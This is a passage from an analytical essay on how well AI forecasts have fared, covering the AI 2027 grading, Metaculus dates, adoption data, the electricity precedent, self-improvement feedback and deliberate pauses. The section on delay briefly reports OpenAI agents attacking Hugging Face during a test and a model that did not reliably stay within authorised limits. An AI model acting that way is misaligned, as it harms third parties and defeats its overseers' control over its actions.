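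The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple over the next year, and it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

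The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% to a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to establish much, and a fourth was cancelled because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. The biological forecast failed because many people argued correctly that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, but overlooked the other way to meet the threshold, which was to help people with only basic training.

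### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month. In it, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The forecasters included many numbers so that people could check the scenario, and in early 2026 they checked it themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

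They gave each numerical prediction a pace, with 1 meaning that reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI reached that value in about October, after six months. A simple calculation gives a pace of 2/6, or about 0.33.

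The authors then grouped the numbers by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. They summarised this as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the authors considered less important than what AI could do. The method they chose made their scenario look worse, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to flatter their own work.

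At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it places at the start of 2027 would happen in late 2027, 32 months after April 2025 instead of 21. Events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029, after 51 months instead of 33. The authors expected the real dates to be somewhat later, because computing power and the number of researchers probably can't keep growing as fast.

Individual results depended a lot on what the authors compared them with:

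- METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path they had originally drawn, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
- SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- AI's effect on the speed of software research scored just 17%. One of the authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect at the start.

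The last result shows a weakness in the method. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI speeds up programmers by 20% and expects this to reach 40% a year later. She then learns that the true starting figure was 5%, and over the year it rises to 20%. The speed-up has grown by 15 points, not far from the 20 she expected, but the method puts its pace at zero because it has only reached her original starting estimate. The authors had reason to revise their figure, because after they published, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

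Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and summarized it as 75%, which would bring automated coding in mid-2027. The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up, because they also changed the method. They dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench.

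The authors rated the scenario's narrative more favorably than its numerical predictions, but some of the narrative was easy to get right. They admit that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. They found two clear errors. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead in early 2026 was two months at most. They had also described China's leadership merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and putting great effort into acquiring chips, but they know of no sign that this has happened.

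If AI progresses more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, that doesn't mean its authors' own forecasts were too early by the same amount. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, and says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario.

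Both men have revised their dates several times. When Kokotajlo pushed his back in 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared the scenario dead. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

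He and his colleagues shortened their timelines again after a METR report in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they moved in the right direction but that some people are now overreacting. His post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also complains that many people had ignored months of similar evidence from the companies, so they were correcting an old mistake rather than responding to news.

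### How the Metaculus dates moved

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that combines its users' predictions into one distribution. Two of its questions about general AI have drawn more than 1,500 forecasters each. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and one on an old video game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder conditions, including that a robot must assemble a complicated model car. The table gives the median forecast dates from saved copies of the question pages, including one kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki.

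| Copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Anthony, October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

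The forecast date for general AI moved three years later in one year, then almost two and a half years earlier in eight months. The first move is odd because AI won gold at the mathematics olympiad that year and its score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40%. Perhaps forecasters decided that benchmark scores meant less than they had thought, or paid more attention to the model car requirement. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to about 1,800, so new arrivals may explain some of the change.

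A single date from this series could make the community look increasingly hopeful or increasingly doubtful, depending on the month, so the ranges give a fairer picture. In October 2026, the middle half of the distribution for the first general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a range that includes every median the table gives for that question.

None of the median dates has passed, but two of the lower-quartile dates have. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December 2025, and in February 2025 they gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by 10 October 2026. Both questions were still open in late October 2026. Events with a 25% chance usually don't happen, so these results provide almost no evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. By late October the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which had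 already passed. Taken literally, this means forecasters saw about a one in four chance that a system meeting the conditions had already appeared but Metaculus had not yet resolved the question.

### Do benchmarks come early and practical results late?

Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, forecasters should trust benchmark trends but add years to any forecast that depends on practical use.

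The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI and Google, which have released data on the work their staff hand to AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this data with the task lengths that METR's trend and *AI 2027* imply. The tasks that AI completed reliably on the job were far shorter than either projection implied. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly than either projection from June to October 2026, so the gap was widening. Naam blames benchmark design, because tests that a computer can mark automatically favour tidy tasks with clear answers.

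The data cover only four months, and Naam had little to use from Anthropic, which publishes less detail. Staff may also hand over messier work as the models improve, which would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the models' ability. Still, a forecaster who wants to know what AI will do in an office should give these figures more weight than METR's. *AI 2027* was also least accurate on a practical measure, the speed of software research, and driverless cars took years to go from a convincing demonstration to a service.

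The enthusiasts in the 2025 survey, by contrast, underestimated revenue by almost half. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Customers wouldn't pay this much for systems that were only good at tests, although revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company can sell. Most of the panel also underestimated AI's use at work, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%.

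Forecasts about the wider economy have mostly held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Public concern about technology rose far less than the 2025 survey expected, and the *AI 2027* team calls this its biggest error.

Proving a new theorem is a real result, but it also looks a lot like solving a benchmark problem, so mathematics doesn't fit on either side of the division. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. The median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

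OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Two months later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians may need years to accept either result. If either holds up, Todd's 7% forecast would have a squared error of 0.86, where the worst possible is 1. The LEAP panel's error would be 0.16, but only because its question allowed fifteen years.

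Whether a result counts as early also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. The FrontierMath result was on time for the 421 enthusiasts but very early for Todd, who forecast it half a year later and was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Events moved faster than the cautious groups expected but lagged behind a deliberately fast scenario, as its writers found. Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. This is similar to Sergey Brin's driverless cars, which took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as promised.

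A fair comparison of commercial and research forecasts needs the same people to make both over the same period. State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review run by investors, comes close. Its writers have made 69 one-year forecasts since 2018 and graded 33 of them as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In the forecasts up to 2024, with half marks for partly right answers, they scored 75% on companies and products, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, so they predicted commercial results better than research. But they chose their own questions, and hardware may have scored lower because those forecasts were bolder. Most of their misses came true later or seemed to be heading that way, such as a 2018 forecast that chips would become part of the trade war between the United States and China.

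*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also contains both kinds of forecast, but few are settled. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was a commercial prediction that freely available models would fade.

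All these tallies are biased towards early arrivals. Suppose ten milestones each have a median date of 2030, and the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so that five arrive before 2030 and five after. Somebody who counts at the end of 2026 might find that two have arrived, both years early, and conclude that forecasters are too cautious. The late ones can't be counted as late until 2030 has passed. Mullins's average date errors had the same bias, because they left out events that hadn't happened. Questions with a fixed date that has passed, such as the 2025 survey's, don't have this bias. In that survey, forecasters underestimated two benchmarks and revenue, and overestimated one benchmark and public concern. Seven questions from a single year are too few to show that benchmarks tend to arrive earlier than forecast and practical results later.

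## How far old technologies are a guide to AI

If AI improves faster on tests than at work, electricity offers a precedent. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the motors did not greatly raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow a similar course. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, so they accept that it may transform the economy. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, a superintelligent entity that acts largely on its own.

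Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides give large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of an innovation, meaning a product that people can use. Diffusion begins when individuals build simple apps with such products, and continues as people adapt to what the products make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes could do serious harm, use lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. This claim is about adoption and consequences, so a record benchmark score can't refute it.

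The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is correct, since a very different technology could also start slowly. Even Karnofsky's claim that AI could make this the most important century in history is compatible with a slow first decade. To use electricity as a guide, a forecaster has to know why its effects took so long and whether the same causes apply to AI.

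### Why electric motors took forty years

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned iron shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). All the shafts turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

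Manufacturers changed this system in steps:

1. **Line shaft drive, from about 1883.** A motor replaced the steam engine, and the shafts and belts stayed. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive, from about the late 1890s.** Each of several motors turned a short shaft that served one group of machines.
3. **Unit drive, widespread in the 1920s.** Each machine had its own motor.

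Unit drive did far more than save energy. Without heavy shafts overhead, manufacturers could build lighter, single-story factories and place machines in the order of the work. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

In 1889 electric motors supplied about 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower that drove American factory machinery, or 0.3%. Steam still supplied around 80% at the turn of the century. The economic historian Paul David studied this delay because it resembled a puzzle of his own time, when companies were buying computers but productivity was growing slowly. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

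David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

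Much of the delay arose because factory owners had no reason to scrap plants that still worked. Electricity from public utilities also became much cheaper from about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new buildings. But David and Wright argue that labour was important too. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. This gave employers a stronger reason to reorganise work.

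The forty-year delay is a poor estimate for the next technology because it depended on the price of power, the cost of labour and the age of the factories, and might have been much shorter if these had been different. David's account is more useful as a list of causes to look for. He warned that the comparison with computers had many limits if taken too literally.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) still thought such transitions were slow. He wrote that the new equipment, skills, laws and forms of organisation typically take "decades, rather than years". He used the term "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of old age, for the error of seeing a distant future clearly while missing the obstacles just ahead. The companies that promised driverless taxis made roughly this error.

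David expected computers to raise productivity growth eventually. American productivity growth had already picked up when he wrote, and it slowed again after about 2004, so his use of the precedent was at best partly successful.

### Software without new factories

Office workers can start using AI on the computers they already have. A developer can also give every customer a better model overnight, whereas nobody could improve all the motors in America at once.

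Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in a later guide to their essay, that meaningful integration takes time even when access is instant. The Taftville mill supports this, since its owners installed a new source of power quickly but left the looms where they were. A hospital can give every doctor a chatbot in a day, but it will take much longer to decide which diagnoses a doctor must check, who is liable for a mistake, and how to train junior staff who no longer handle routine cases.

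The hospital's existing procedures are like the old factories, because they still work and replacing them costs money. But a procedure is usually cheaper to replace than a building, and a new company has no old procedures to replace. AI can also help write the new procedures, whereas a motor could not help design a factory. These differences are good reasons to expect a shorter delay than electricity had, but we can't tell from them how much shorter.

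### AI that speeds up AI research

A stronger reason to doubt the precedent is that AI may accelerate its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether AI already does this enough to change the trend. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

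Their main feedback loop runs through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power that a developer needs to train a model of given ability. Better algorithms make a more capable model, a more capable model makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms

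- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- **Points gained from better algorithms.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It rises about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).
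- **Research gain per point.** Nobody has measured this well, so they work out how large it would have to be. The product exceeds 1 if the gain is more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point.

They then make a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln(4) / 16, or about 9% per point.

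Suppose a company makes its algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, so its next model gains 6.5 points. At 9%, research then becomes about 1.8 times as productive, which eventually makes the algorithms another 1.8 times as efficient. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the acceleration fades. At just over 15%, each round would be at least as large as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. Other figures in their paper show how uncertain this is. They list one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table combines these figures, assuming that research effort still triples every year. A value above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

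| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubled productivity | Loop strength if AI quadrupled productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the two high figures together pass the threshold. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, as the paper acknowledges, and it covers only engineering tasks, which are one part of research. Research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold, which would lower the estimated return to research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. But spreading the gain evenly over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

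Two of the nine economists give a similar caveat in a note from METR (2026). They call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Some evidence suggests that the loop is strengthening. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth in late August. But the chart measures spending, and the researchers may have gained less from the last hundred dollars than from the first.

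*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more dramatic result. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. The two papers, both co-written by Basil Halperin, don't contradict each other, because the simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research, while Cunningham's calculation concerns AI that people still direct.

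Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more waste and repetition. Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives a simple example of how this could happen. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would only halve, and progress would then stop until somebody improved the other part.

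The loop could also lead to very rapid progress in AI research while AI spreads through the rest of the economy at a normal pace. AI may become excellent at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work whose quality takes months to judge.

### What the adoption figures count

Access to AI has spread far faster than electric motors did. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. That figure doesn't measure how much each person used it. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reported that 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

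The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they use AI. About 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If use by firms follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, these two figures are enough for a rough projection:

- In November there were 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22 firms using AI for each firm that didn't.
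- In July there were 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.28.
- The ratio grew by a factor of 1.285 in eight months, or about 1.46 a year.
- At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by late 2029.

Rounding alone makes this date uncertain. AI use would reach half of firms in early 2031 if the true shares were 18.5% and 21.5%, but in early 2029 if they were 17.5% and 22.5%. The growth factor is close to that of closed cars in the early 1920s (1.48 a year) and well above that of electric power in factories between 1919 and 1929 (1.15 a year).

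But the comparison with electricity favours AI, because the factory figures measure horsepower, while the Census figure counts firms. A firm that uses AI at all counts in full, and a roofing company with five employees counts as much as a national retailer. Under a similar rule, the Taftville mill would have counted as fully electrified in 1895.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These are opinions about whole firms, so an executive could easily miss a small gain in one department.

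Software should be where AI has changed work the most. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, though, because good programmers often improve a program by deleting code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or about twice as much per release. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. Some of the extra work may also have improved existing programs, which a count of releases would miss.

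On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that use and economic effect lag well behind access. Their estimate of "decades" looks too long for simple use by firms, if the Census trend continues, but may be right for reorganising hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes are serious. All these figures measure people's use of AI as a tool, so they are little help in predicting how quickly companies would adopt a system that could do a whole job without supervision.

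### Forecasting by multiplying steps

A forecaster can list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities, instead of choosing one old technology for comparison. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this approach and was written for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed at scale. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%.

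Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
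| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%, and changing one of them makes little difference. If the chance of running AI for under $25 an hour were 80% instead of 16%, the product would still be only 2%. To get 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79%, rather than 58%.

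Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any list of ten steps is "almost fated" to give a low answer. An invented forecast with only three steps shows why. Suppose somebody wants to know whether one American household in ten will have a robot that does general chores by 2035:

- Robots can do the chores reliably: 0.5.
- Makers can sell them for the price of a small car: 0.5.
- One household in ten wants one at that price: 0.3.

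The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 7.5%. This is correct if the three steps are independent. But a breakthrough in AI would probably help with all three, because a robot with better software can use cheaper parts and do more of what buyers want. Suppose there is an even chance that such a breakthrough happens soon:

- With it, the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and the product is 0.32.
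- Without it, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the product is 0.004.
- The overall chance is (0.32 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.162.

Each step still has the same average probability as before, but the answer has more than doubled, to 16%. A forecaster could also get 16% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, if each one assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. Once we learn that robots can do the chores, a breakthrough is much more likely to have happened, so the next two probabilities should rise. Most people struggle to raise them enough.

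The list may also leave out another route to the same result. For example, makers could rent out robots controlled by remote workers, which would not need software good enough to do the chores alone. If this had a 10% chance of succeeding where the first route failed, the total probability would be 0.162 + 0.838 × 0.1 = 0.246, or about 25%. The forecast has more than tripled without a change to the estimate for any single step.

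Errors can also make the estimate too high. The list has no step for insurers or safety regulators, and adding a necessary step with an 80% chance would reduce the first route's probability from 16% to 13%. Success at one step can also make success at another less likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both main objections. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and adjusted the probability of each step for the success of earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than we do today. They also thought it would face a higher risk of war and regulation, which lowers the combined probability.

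Their answer is more careful than simply multiplying the probabilities, but it depends on AI doing little to help with the later steps. They were pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware improvements, because chips face known physical limits. If the feedback loop that Cunningham's team studied became strong, better AI could instead make software that reduces the cost of running AI, and it might help to design robots and factories. Several of the first five probabilities would then rise together, so the dispute about self-improvement is also about how closely these steps are correlated.

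The method failed in a well-known case during the 2016 US election. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, and an even chance at each gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. Critics repeat this example because the forecast failed so badly, so it can't show how often multiplied forecasts are wrong. But it does show the danger of multiplying fixed chances, because a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, and his chances at the fourth should rise.

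### Delay on purpose

Most technology forecasts estimate how fast people can build something and leave out the possibility that they will decide to wait. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included deliberate delay, giving a 70% chance of avoiding delay from regulation and a 90% chance of avoiding AI-caused delay, or a 63% chance of avoiding both.

In 2026, OpenAI delayed some of its own work. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), published by OpenAI, says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported a broader pause, which OpenAI said it would end only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the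 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast that covers years. If METR's time horizon doubles every 89 to 207 days, a two-week pause would leave it 5% to 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. A three-month pause at the faster rate would leave it about half as long. A pause by one company delays the world's most advanced AI only if its rivals pause too or are too far behind to overtake it.

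If a company finishes a model but shelves it, a forecast that somebody would build it by October may be right, while a forecast that the public could use it by then is wrong. People who write forecasting questions about AI should specify whether they mean building a model or releasing it. Outsiders also can't easily test an unreleased model, so public benchmark scores may fall behind what companies can do.

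These delays were responses to what the models had done, which makes them harder to forecast than a depression or a pandemic. If more capable systems cause more serious incidents, rapid progress will make a pause more likely. Forecasts extrapolated from years without pauses will then tend to be too early, even if they are right about how fast engineers could go.

### Forecasts that change the result

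A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts, as Moore's law did once it became the chip industry's roadmap. Each company had reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to. The accuracy of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it looks, since a forecaster can't assume that makers of household robots will coordinate similarly. Even in the chip industry, coordination didn't stop miniaturisation from becoming harder and more expensive, and the industry published the last edition of its international roadmap in 2016.

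AI has no equivalent roadmap, but forecasts affect how much money it gets. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If investors believe a forecast of rapid progress, they pay for more chips and researchers, which makes rapid progress more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also quote Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor. Clark knows more about AI than most forecasters, but he can also help make his forecast come true, as Alexander Graham Bell could with the telephone.

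A forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts. A prediction that AI will cause a disaster may lead a government to regulate AI, and a prediction of huge data centres may prompt their future neighbours to object. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, anyone who later scores the forecast will struggle to tell whether the forecaster was wrong or people acted on the warning.
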